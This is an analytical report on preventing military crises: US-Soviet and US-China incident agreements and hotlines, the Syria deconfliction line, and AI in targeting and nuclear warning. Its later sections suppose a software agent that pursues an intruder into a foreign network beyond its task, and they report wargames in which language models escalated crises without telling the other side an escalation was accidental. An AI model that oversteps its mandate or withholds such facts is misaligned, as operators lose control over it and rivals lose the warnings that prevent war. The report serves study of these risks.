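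In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the agreement's rules near the USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M.J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could then claim that Washington had breached the agreement and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The delegation went but declined the usual lavish entertainment, and its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

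Cifrino's argument depended on the review being a duty under the agreement, because Washington could have cancelled an ordinary exchange visit without legal consequences. After a US officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, was killed in East Germany, the United States postponed the 1985 review by six months but did not cancel it. The reviews continued with Russia after the Cold War. The US Navy reported that they resumed after the two sides skipped the 2020 review because of the pandemic.

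### How much the agreement reduced incidents

Pedrozo, citing the retired US admiral Eric McVadon, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 US and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident, which Pedrozo partly credits to the agreement.

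These figures do not show how much of the fall the agreement caused. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, note that incidents had already dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, after the United States had complained but before negotiations began. Incidents rose again in 1970, when the Soviet Union held an exercise with more than 200 ships. Incidents could therefore fall without an agreement if Moscow wanted them to.

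By 1972 the US and Soviet governments both had reasons to want restraint at sea. Redden and Saunders give most weight to the fear that a clash between large fleets would escalate, perhaps to the use of nuclear weapons. They add that each side had crews to protect, because both were spying on each other from ships and aircraft all over the world, and that political relations were improving. A Soviet interpreter also said privately that naval leaders in Moscow worried about young captains who lacked the skill to operate close to US ships. Redden and Saunders call the agreement's procedures invaluable, but by their account the procedures helped two sides that already wanted restraint.

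Shared interests do not seem to be the whole explanation, because harassment returned only briefly when relations soured in 1983. After a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, the Soviet Navy interfered with US and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the interference stopped. At the 1984 review, the Soviet delegation worked hard to restore confidence. Winkler quotes a US delegate who explained that the agreement set the Soviet Navy apart from the other Soviet services, because it alone dealt directly with its American counterpart. The Soviet Navy stood to lose that distinction if the agreement failed.

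The 1983 case is better evidence for the agreement than the annual totals, because behaviour changed soon after the protest, at a time of great hostility. It suggests that the agreement gave two navies that mostly wanted safety a way to correct each other. Dangerous encounters did not end, however. Pedrozo notes an exception in 1988, when US and Soviet ships collided off Crimea. In April 2016, a Russian fighter rolled around a US reconnaissance plane.

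### Dangerous military activities

In June 1989 the most senior US and Soviet officers signed a second agreement that extended the approach to land forces and to new kinds of interference. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) lists four activities: entering the other side's territory by accident or in an emergency, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering forces in an agreed "Special Caution Area", and harmfully interfering with command and control networks. It applies only in peacetime and when the two sides' forces are near each other. Officials said at the time that it covered only unintentional acts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*.

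Under the 1989 rule on command networks, personnel who detect harmful interference "may inform" the other side's forces if they believe those forces are causing it. If the recipients find that their own activities are the cause, they must act quickly to end the interference. The 1971 nuclear agreement, by contrast, required the parties to report interference with missile warning systems. The weaker 1989 wording suits an ordinary exercise, in which an officer may not want to reveal that jamming has worked.

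The annexes give radio frequencies for ships, aircraft and ground units, and signals for crews who cannot reach each other by radio or do not share a language. The two sides must also test the channels. If an aircraft has to land on the other side's territory, the host must look after the crew, help to repair the aircraft and let the crew contact their defence attaché as soon as possible. A Joint Military Commission meets at least once a year to consider compliance. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* counted both the 1972 and the 1989 agreements as still in force in January 2020.

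### The Syria line

Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015, while a US-led coalition was already flying there against the Islamic State (ISIS). The US and Russian militaries soon signed a memorandum on air safety. As Ferdinando reports in *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria*, it called for professional flying, set radio frequencies for aircrews, and established a communication line on the ground and a working group to address problems. It did not provide for sharing intelligence or targets. It covered crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to Inside Defense, and the Pentagon withheld the exact terms at Russia's request.

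On 17 September 2016, coalition aircraft near Deir ez-Zor attacked fighters they believed were ISIS but who were probably allied with the Syrian government, Russia's partner. The coalition had taken the unprecedented step of telling Russian officers about the strike in advance, but gave a location several kilometres off. The Russians did not object beforehand, perhaps because of that error.

When the strikes began, Russian officers saw the mistake and called the line. According to CNN (2016), they asked for their designated contact, who was unavailable. Another officer offered to take a message, but the Russians hung up. They called back, again declined to leave a message, and waited on hold. Fifteen of the 32 strikes took place in the 27 minutes between the first call and the end of the attack. The coalition stopped as soon as it understood the warning. Air Force Times (2016) puts the total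 at 37 strikes and identifies the officer the Russians refused to tell as a colonel.

The US military could confirm 15 deaths. Russia counted 62, and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, reported 84, according to CNN and Pellerin's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation*. Both sides contributed to the delay. The US command centre relied on one officer for contact with the Russians, and the Russian callers would not give an urgent warning to anyone else. The US investigation recommended passing critical information to whoever was available, and the investigation's leader said in November that the command had already made the change.

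After a US aircraft shot down a Syrian fighter-bomber in June 2017, the Russian Defence Ministry announced that it was ending its cooperation under the memorandum, as TASS's *Russia cuts deconfliction channel with Washington after US downs Syrian jet* (2017) reports. But General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the line had been used within the past few hours. Officers on both sides still had a reason to talk because their aircraft shared the same airspace. Commanders also used calls to coordinate on the ground, where Russian forces generally stayed west of the Euphrates and US forces east of it, as a US participant recalls in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022).

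The line was working in February 2018, when a large force attacked a position held by US troops and their Syrian partners. U.S. Central Command says it immediately called Russian officers to warn them. According to RFE/RL, a Pentagon spokeswoman said the US side used the line before, during and after its counterattack, and that the Russians gave assurances that no Russians were involved. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes the attackers as Russian private military contractors.

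The Russian officers may not have known who was in the attacking force, or they may have preferred to disown it. Either way, their answer made it easier for US commanders to strike without fear of killing Russian soldiers. The call probably helped keep the two armed forces from fighting each other, but it did not save the contractors, since officers can pass on over a line only what they know and are willing to say.

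### Lines and rules between the United States and China

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. US negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it recalled the Cold War. The agreement provides for annual, confidential meetings like those under the 1972 agreement, but it did not include the signals that the US and Soviet navies had developed. Redden and Saunders call it vaguer than the 1972 agreement. They write that the United States wanted the meetings to work out procedures for crews, while China wanted to discuss broader political and military questions.

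The main disagreement is over the exclusive economic zone, the waters within 200 nautical miles of a coast, where the coastal state has special rights over marine resources. The United States and most other countries hold that foreign forces may operate there freely. China regards US surveillance in its zone as illegal and a threat to its security.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese military airfield, and China held its crew for eleven days, until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The United States protested that the flight had been lawful and the interception unsafe. China replied that US reconnaissance aircraft in its zone threatened its national security.

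The 1998 agreement contributed little to ending the crisis. Its parties discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam in September, more than five months later. Redden and Saunders write that contacts between the two militaries were otherwise suspended for more than a year. The United States and China had no equivalent of the 1989 US–Soviet procedure for emergency landings, which would have closely fitted the EP-3 case. The Eurasia Review opinion article *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* calls the 1998 agreement little more than one "to talk about talking".

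The two governments later filled many of the gaps. They set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. In April 2014, at a meeting that China hosted, 21 Pacific navies reaffirmed a voluntary code of signals and conduct for unplanned encounters at sea. Later that year the United States and China signed two memoranda. One covers notifying each other of major military activities and has an annex on crisis notification. The other sets rules of behaviour for encounters between ships and, through an annex added in 2015, between aircraft. It repeats the 1972 warning against simulated attacks almost word for word.

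In February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call and the Chinese side refused. The telephone link and the annex on crisis notification already existed, so a lack of equipment or procedure does not explain the refusal. China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to reopen the military channels when he met President Joe Biden in San Francisco that November.

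### Why calls go unanswered

One explanation is that Chinese officers cannot take a call without permission from political leaders. Doshi (2020) describes the Communist Party as reluctant to give the military authority over crisis management. He suggested that this reluctance might ease because Xi had tighter control of the armed forces than his predecessors. The 2023 refusal came after Xi had gained that control, so either the reluctance persisted or the refusal had another cause. The need for permission also explains a slow answer better than a refusal.

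The rank of the signatories may matter too. Warner and Gorshkov signed the 1972 agreement on behalf of their heads of government, while the US–China texts are agreements between defence ministries. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that one ministry's signature does not bind the rest of the Chinese state, and that the central government has repeatedly ordered the defence ministry to break off agreed contacts. It proposes an agreement between the two governments instead.

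Another explanation is that safer encounters would help the United States continue operations that China wants to stop. Redden and Saunders argue that China harasses US ships and aircraft to make surveillance riskier and more costly. A reliable line and careful flying would remove much of that risk, and answering calls about such encounters could look like accepting the flights. They quote a Chinese officer who told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, "but we care about national security more". They also note that the two navies behaved professionally towards each other off the Horn of Africa, where China was not trying to keep anyone out. This supports their view, since poor training or a general dislike of communication would have caused trouble there too.

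Chinese accounts accept part of this reasoning but blame the United States. In these accounts, US surveillance reflects Cold War thinking and is incompatible with a cooperative relationship, and a coastal state may limit foreign military activity in its zone. According to a commentary published by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS 2024), most encounters are safe and professional, but provocative US operations close to China undermine the agreed rules. On this view, a line can help manage encounters but does not address the US operations that cause them.

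Officers may also avoid calls because they fear blame. Soviet admirals could admit a pilot's mistake because nobody outside the room would hear of it. Today, as the U.S. Naval Institute article points out, commanders are more likely to learn of an alleged offence from social media, and a Chinese admiral who admitted bad flying would embarrass the country in public. Publishing its evidence helps the United States put pressure on China, but it probably also makes a private admission less likely. It is hard to test whether fear of blame is the cause, because an officer who avoids a call seldom records why.

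Governments also refuse contact to show displeasure. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, most of China's suspensions of military contacts have followed US actions concerning Taiwan. China's refusal of the Pentagon's call in 2023 fits this pattern of punishment, though that crisis did not begin over Taiwan. The balloon was already down when the Pentagon called, so China could refuse without increasing the danger much. The restoration of contacts at a summit also suggests that they were a political bargaining chip. The United States has similarly cut contacts, with the Defense Department suspending and then restricting military contacts with China after the 2001 collision. During the Cold War, Washington suspended other military exchanges with the Soviet Union and postponed the 1985 review, but it treated the Incidents at Sea meetings as too useful to give up.

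These explanations are compatible, and different ones probably apply to different cases. China's wish to stop US surveillance best explains the dangerous interceptions, and its wish to punish best explains the refused call. Most of the evidence about Chinese motives comes from American writers who infer them from behaviour and public statements, so the relative importance of each motive remains uncertain.

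Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 agreement, opposed any Chinese version of the 1972 agreement. He argued that the legal dispute made it futile and that it would raise the Chinese navy's prestige and budget. His point about prestige has lost force as that navy has grown. He also noted that Chinese civilian agencies and commercial vessels carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009, and that an agreement between navies would not bind them. In March 2009, for example, only one of the five Chinese vessels that obstructed the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable belonged to the navy. His objection about civilian vessels still stands, and *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) likewise finds that talks on naval risk have left out coastguards and similar forces, some of them heavily armed.

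### When a line is answered

A line works best when both sides fear the same accident and neither gains from leaving the other uncertain. A drafter cannot create that interest, but can remove many of the other reasons for silence. The record supports eight provisions:

1. Any duty officer may receive a message, and the caller must give it to whoever answers. The text should name an office that is staffed day and night, never an individual.
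2. The duty officer may confirm receipt, and report basic facts such as the time, place and type of craft, without asking political leaders first. Confirming receipt need not involve explaining or admitting anything.
3. A fuller reply has a deadline. Under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures among European and North American states, a government that receives a question about unusual military activity must answer within 48 hours, and the questioner may then request a meeting within another 48. That is too slow for a collision, but a drafter could require confirmation within minutes and allow two days for the explanation.
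4. Calling or answering concedes nothing about the law. The 1989 agreement left rights of navigation and overflight unaffected. A US–China text could add that neither side accepts the other's view of the exclusive economic zone by using the line.
5. Both sides keep messages and review meetings confidential, and neither may treat a report as an admission of fault.
6. The line and the annual review continue when the governments suspend other military contacts. The agreement should make both of them duties, and somebody with authority to bind the whole government should sign it.
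7. The two sides test the line regularly and use it for routine business, so that a call does not itself look like a sign of crisis.
8. The agreement lists every force that might be involved. The 1989 agreement counted the US Coast Guard and the Soviet Border Troops as armed forces. A text for the South China Sea would also need to cover maritime agencies, and make each government answerable for civilian vessels that act on its orders.

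## Where AI sits in military command and how it could start a crisis

Armed forces already use AI to recognise objects in images, combine intelligence, suggest targets and steer uncrewed craft. Officially, people still decide when to use force, and governments keep the tightest control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But commanders rely on reports from sensors and staff, and AI increasingly shapes those reports. The most likely AI crisis in the next few years would start with an uncrewed craft or a badly chosen target rather than in nuclear command.

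### From sensor to order

Detection is the most established use. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used image-recognition models to find and classify objects in surveillance data. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) reports that the software company Palantir later took over the project, and that the resulting Maven Smart System has become a central part of NATO's intelligence and surveillance programme. An analyst can check a detection by looking at the image, but only if there is time and the model has not missed the object.

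Data fusion combines many sources into one view of the battlefield. Ukraine used another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, to merge commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, which helped its forces strike Russian positions from long range during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. The United States wants to connect the sensors and commanders of all its armed services, and of some allies, through a plan called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) divides the plan into "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly to "make sense", where software organises and analyses incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. Errors are harder to spot in fused data than in a single image, because the commander may see only a symbol on a map and not the conflicting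 reports behind it.

Israel has used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, to produce lists of targets from satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Gospel lists buildings and Lavender lists people, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a person as a target. The Israeli military disputes this account and says analysts check each target. If the report is accurate, a person formally approved the strike in those cases but had little time to find a mistake.

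Language models can draft options and orders. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have already built command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes the steps of an attack. Some contractors have also partnered with leading AI companies, whose models Fujimoto and Benz expect to be added to existing military tools. China has made "intelligentization", its term for adopting AI and related technologies, an official part of its military modernisation. Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. This research does not show that Chinese commanders plan real operations this way.

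AI also steers some of the craft that carry out orders. The US Navy is introducing small uncrewed boats that can scout contested waters, and the US Air Force is developing drones to fly alongside piloted aircraft. China displayed large uncrewed submarines at its military parade in September 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same year that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets on its own. Jamming in Ukraine often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have a strong reason to let drones finish attacks without one.

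US rules for autonomous weapons depend on a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Pentagon Directive 3000.09 imposes but has never clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to clarify this requirement in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or shut a system down, and records of how the system selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the committee's bill with a version the full House had passed by mid-October.

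The proposed repository is relevant to crisis communication because a military can report an AI incident only if its own people have noticed it. The committee based much of its text on a bill that would require operators to be able to detect unintended behaviour as well as stop it (U.S. Senate, 2026). But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the previous year's defence act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, many meant to speed up adoption.

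China has not formalised comparable principles for its own forces, according to Mishra and colleagues. But it acknowledged the danger in a 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan, in which it warned of "strategic miscalculation" and "escalation of conflicts".

### What governments allow in nuclear command

US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear order, distinguishes between informing a decision and making it. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. His successor, Richard Correll, answered written questions from the Senate Armed Services Committee before his confirmation in 2025 (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). He agreed that only the president should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and he supported adding new kinds of sensors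 to missile warning, which he expected to make warnings more accurate.

Warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) points to efficiency gains from using AI to plan and to predict when equipment will need maintenance, but warns that some risks are inherent in machine learning. The table sets out the US position for each link in the nuclear chain.

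| Link | US position on AI |
|---|---|
| Sensors | AI may help to detect and track objects |
| Assessment | AI may sort, compare and present data to the officers who judge it |
| Decision | Only the president decides; the Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI to decide on a launch or detonation |
| Sending the order | AI should not compromise the checks that show an order is genuine |
| Carrying it out | People must take positive action |

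The positions on sending and carrying out an order come from section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, in which Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the section and reports that the Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026. The section's title, as listed in the AI law database AGORA (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), begins "Sense of Congress", which normally introduces an opinion rather than an enforceable rule.

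The quoted principle in section 1638 also leaves a gap, because it covers only the execution of decisions on nuclear use. President Joe Biden's administration wanted a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing those decisions, according to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024). Under section 1638, a president could give an order in person, based on a warning assembled entirely by software, without clearly breaching the principle. The Senate committee's draft would not close this gap, and it omits a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

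AI could also reach nuclear decisions through systems that the military bought for other purposes. Strategic Command remains responsible for the integrity of the missile warning system, but Space Command now runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the software that combines their data. Integrating NC3 is also one of the five lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan for joint command. If analysts adopt an AI tool to track conventional missiles, its output could be used in nuclear warning without anyone deciding to put AI there.

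Much less is public about China. President Xi Jinping affirmed with Biden in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Beijing has not explained what this means for its warning systems. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military describes a move towards launching a counterstrike before incoming missiles land. According to the report, China has satellites that can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre in three to four minutes. China traditionally planned to absorb a strike before retaliating, which would have given its leaders time to find out what had happened. Launching on warning would leave them only minutes, which would give them a strong reason to automate the assessment. No public evidence shows that they have used AI to do so.

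Russia's best-known automated system, Perimeter, is older than modern AI. The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s to send launch orders to its missile forces if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, leaders must first activate it, its sensors must then detect nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command, and a small crew in a bunker takes the final step. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was in service. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered uncrewed torpedo that would have to cross an ocean largely by itself, and announced a test in October 2025. Moscow has not disclosed how far either system relies on trained models.

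Governments may find automation attractive because it frightens their rivals. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A rival may doubt that a leader would order retaliation that would destroy both countries, but has less reason to doubt that a machine nobody can call off would carry it out. A false alarm would also be far more dangerous, because nobody could stop the machine from retaliating.

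### How people caught three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the US military's live warning computers. Screens at the air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though President Jimmy Carter was not on board. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and within about six minutes concluded that the alarm was false.

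The computers failed again on 3 June 1980. A faulty 46-cent chip put stray 2s into messages that should have reported zero missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that didn't fit a real attack, different command posts saw different figures, and the sensors had detected no launch. The fault recurred three days later.

The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down the South Korean airliner. Satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to report before ground radars could confirm anything, and he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new satellite system. The satellites had mistaken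 sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

In all three cases, officers had something to compare with the alarm. The Americans had separate sensors, and Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like. Well-designed AI could have helped by comparing the 1979 display with the raw sensor data in seconds, or by flagging the 1980 figures as impossible. In 1983, a model trained on years of satellite images might have learned which angles of sunlight cause false signals.

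But AI could also have removed the clues people used. In 1980 officers could see that their screens disagreed. A fusion system that merged all sources into one assessment, such as "attack likely, 94 per cent", might have hidden the disagreement. The 1979 scenario would have been a particularly hard test. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train a warning model largely on simulations. The false attack was itself a simulation, so the model might have classified it as a real attack with high confidence.

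A model that is usually right may also be harder to doubt, because people tend to accept a machine's output when it has a good record. Psychologists call this automation bias. Petrov distrusted his warning system partly because it was new.

Suppose a real attack has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and the warning system would always detect it but produces one serious false alarm a year. Then only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If AI cuts false alarms to one every ten years, about one alarm in 100 is real. That is a great improvement, but about 99 per cent of alarms are still false. The officers on duty need to be as sceptical as their predecessors, even though they have much less practice and may never have seen a false alarm before.

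The 1979 alarm also shows why a rival might want an explanation. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter within days to complain of the danger, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. The 1971 agreement did not clearly require Washington to tell him about the alarm, because its provisions on warning systems cover unidentified objects and interference, and the alarm involved neither. For the same reason, the agreement would not clearly require a country to report a similar error by an AI model.

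### Six ways AI could start or speed a crisis

The six paths below differ in who learns of the problem first, which determines whether anyone can send a warning. The times are rough estimates, and past accidents are only a partial guide to them.

| Path | Who would probably notice first | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| False detection | Warning officers on the side whose system made the error | Minutes, if separate sensors disagree |
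| Unintended attack by an uncrewed system | The side under attack | Seconds; the operator may take minutes or hours |
| Two automated systems reacting to each other | Local crews on both sides | Seconds or minutes; the cause may take days to establish |
| Advice that narrows options or time | Staff reviewing the decision afterwards | Weeks or months, if ever |
| Corrupted or forged data | Analysts who compare it with another source | Minutes for a crude forgery, months for a subtle one |
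| A software agent acting beyond its task | The rival's network defenders, or the operator's own monitors | Minutes to weeks |

A false detection happens when a model assigns the wrong meaning to a real signal, or finds a signal in noise. The model may be working in conditions unlike those it was trained on, such as unfamiliar weather, a new type of aircraft or an enemy decoy. It can still give a confident answer, because a standard classifier picks the best match among the categories it was trained on. If officers put bombers on alert because of a false detection, the other side will see the bombers without knowing that the alert was a mistake. It may then raise its own alert, which seems to confirm the original alarm.

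In an unintended attack, an uncrewed system uses force when no commander meant it to. It might mistake a fishing boat for a naval drone, cross a boundary because of a navigation error, or continue a mission after losing contact. Older automated weapons have made similar errors. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the plane as an incoming anti-radar missile. The two countries were allies and could investigate together. If a US weapon mistakenly shot down a Chinese aircraft, Beijing would know of the attack at once and would ask whether Washington had ordered it. The US operators might know less than Beijing, especially if they had lost contact with the weapon. Their first message might have to answer an accusation before they knew what had happened.

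Two automated systems can escalate together even when each works as its designers intended. Suppose one side's patrol drones move closer when they detect a threatening manoeuvre, and the other side's drones treat a close approach as threatening and switch on their targeting radars. Each response then triggers the next. Engineers can test their own system thoroughly and still miss this, because they cannot test it against the rival's software.

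The best-documented example of such a loop comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, automated selling helped drive US share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes, before they largely recovered. Prices in a key futures market began to stabilise after an automatic rule stopped trading for five seconds. Armed forces have no shared exchange that can stop both sides, so each government would have to order its own systems to hold back and trust that the other was doing the same.

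Bad advice from an AI system is harder to recognise than a malfunctioning weapon. A decision-support system might present three ways to strike and leave out the option of waiting. It might also attach a deadline, for example by predicting that a target will move in eight minutes. The commander still chooses, but from a list shortened by someone else's assumptions. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, flood them with information and speed up escalation. Samuel (2026), in *Transforming in Contact*, warns that if several offices act on the same recommendation, it may be unclear who is responsible for it.

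Crisis-communication agreements are poorly suited to this path. A government would have to admit that it had followed a poor recommendation, and it might not know it had. The rival would see only a deliberate act by an authorised commander. Experiments can test how strongly AI advice pushes people towards escalation.

Corrupted data, even if the corruption is accidental, can mislead a system that otherwise works well. On 7 May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists, because American planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military office and their databases did not show the embassy's new address. President Bill Clinton apologised, but China's president, Jiang Zemin, did not take his call for several days, and many people in China still believe that the attack was deliberate. An AI targeting system that relied on the same databases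 would probably have made the same error, and could have spread it to many more targets before anyone checked.

An enemy can also corrupt data on purpose. Samuel warns that adversaries could forge or alter shared data streams if agencies do not check where the data came from. Correll said in August 2026 that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Forgers may also target the public. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. A third country or a private group could plant such material to set two rivals against each other. Because both governments would then be victims, a quick call between them could help more than in most of the other cases.

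A software agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, often by operating other software. If an agent defending a military network is told to trace an intruder, it might follow the trail into a foreign computer, even though its operators wanted it to stop at the boundary of their own network. If that computer supports a rival's nuclear command, the rival's defenders could mistake the intrusion for preparation for an attack. The 1971 agreement's duty to report signs of interference with warning systems might apply, but only between the United States and Russia.

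The operators could notice quickly if they recorded and reviewed everything the agent did. Otherwise, discovery would depend on the rival, and intruders often go unnoticed for days. The median was 11 days in the cases that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024. A government that receives a complaint after 11 days must first find out whether the agent was its own.

### Whether AI would give leaders more time

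AI could lower the risk by compensating for human weaknesses. Warning officers get tired, miss faint signals and struggle to compare many sources in a few minutes. Software that compares them in seconds could give a leader more time to think, and a second model could search for reasons to doubt an alarm. More accurate surveillance could reassure a government that its rival is not preparing to attack. Correll's argument for more sensors fits this view, since an error in one sensor is less dangerous if several others can contradict it.

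Uncrewed craft can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. Losing a piloted aircraft would have put him under much more pressure to retaliate. But uncrewed craft may also encourage attacks on them, because a commander who expects little retaliation has less reason to hold fire.

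The opposing case is that rivals will use up the time AI saves by competing to act faster. If one side can assess a threat and strike in five minutes, the other will want to do so in four, and neither leader gains any time to think. AI may also help armed forces find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which nuclear-armed states rely on to survive a first strike. A government that feared losing them might plan to launch earlier, on weaker evidence. Lonergan argues that using AI in the weapons and decisions of two nuclear-armed powers creates new risks even if neither hands full control of its nuclear weapons to machines.

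In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In missile warning, whether the opportunities outweigh the risks depends largely on how militaries install the AI. A tool that works separately from existing sensors and displays and can only raise doubts about an alarm would probably have helped during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A tool that replaces those displays with a single assessment would make officers depend on the model being right. The public US rules do not distinguish between the two designs, since both leave the launch decision to the president.

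The balance of benefits and risks looks worse outside nuclear command. Uncrewed craft are cheap enough to send in large numbers to places where commanders would hesitate to risk a crew, such as the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait. Even if each craft makes fewer mistakes than a human pilot, many more encounters could produce more accidents in total. The rival would usually see those accidents before the operator could explain them.

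## What experiments show about AI advice and escalation

Language models often escalate simulated crises, and small changes to the rules or wording can greatly affect how far they escalate. In the experiment most relevant to crisis communication, models whose moves had escalated by accident never told the other side that the escalation was accidental. These studies tested models, individual people or small teams, usually without the staff and doctrine of a real headquarters, and none was designed to test a hotline.

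### Early wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models play a wargame, an exercise in which players make decisions in an invented crisis. Each game lasted 14 turns and had eight fictional nations, all controlled by the same model. On each turn, a nation could take up to three actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack, and send any number of private or public messages. The researchers scored each action, from minus 2 for a de-escalating step to 60 for a nuclear attack, and averaged the totals across the nations.

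Researchers ran ten games for each of five models in each of three scenarios. Every model escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant fall in its escalation score during the games. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted the jumps.

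Models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm rarely chose nuclear strikes. In the same scenario, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose them. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose them about 7 per cent of the time.

The simulated nations escalated even though they could talk to each other throughout, but the main results do not show whether they would have escalated more without communication. The models are now several generations old, and their instructions gave some of the nations conflicting goals. The experiment shows that models can escalate without being told to, but it is weak evidence of how often a current model would do so.

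*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with people in a scenario much like the incidents that an agreement would cover. In the human version, 214 national security experts formed 48 teams and advised a US president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon to protect an aircraft carrier group from Chinese militia boats. The president then used the weapon, which misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The teams then had to plan a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

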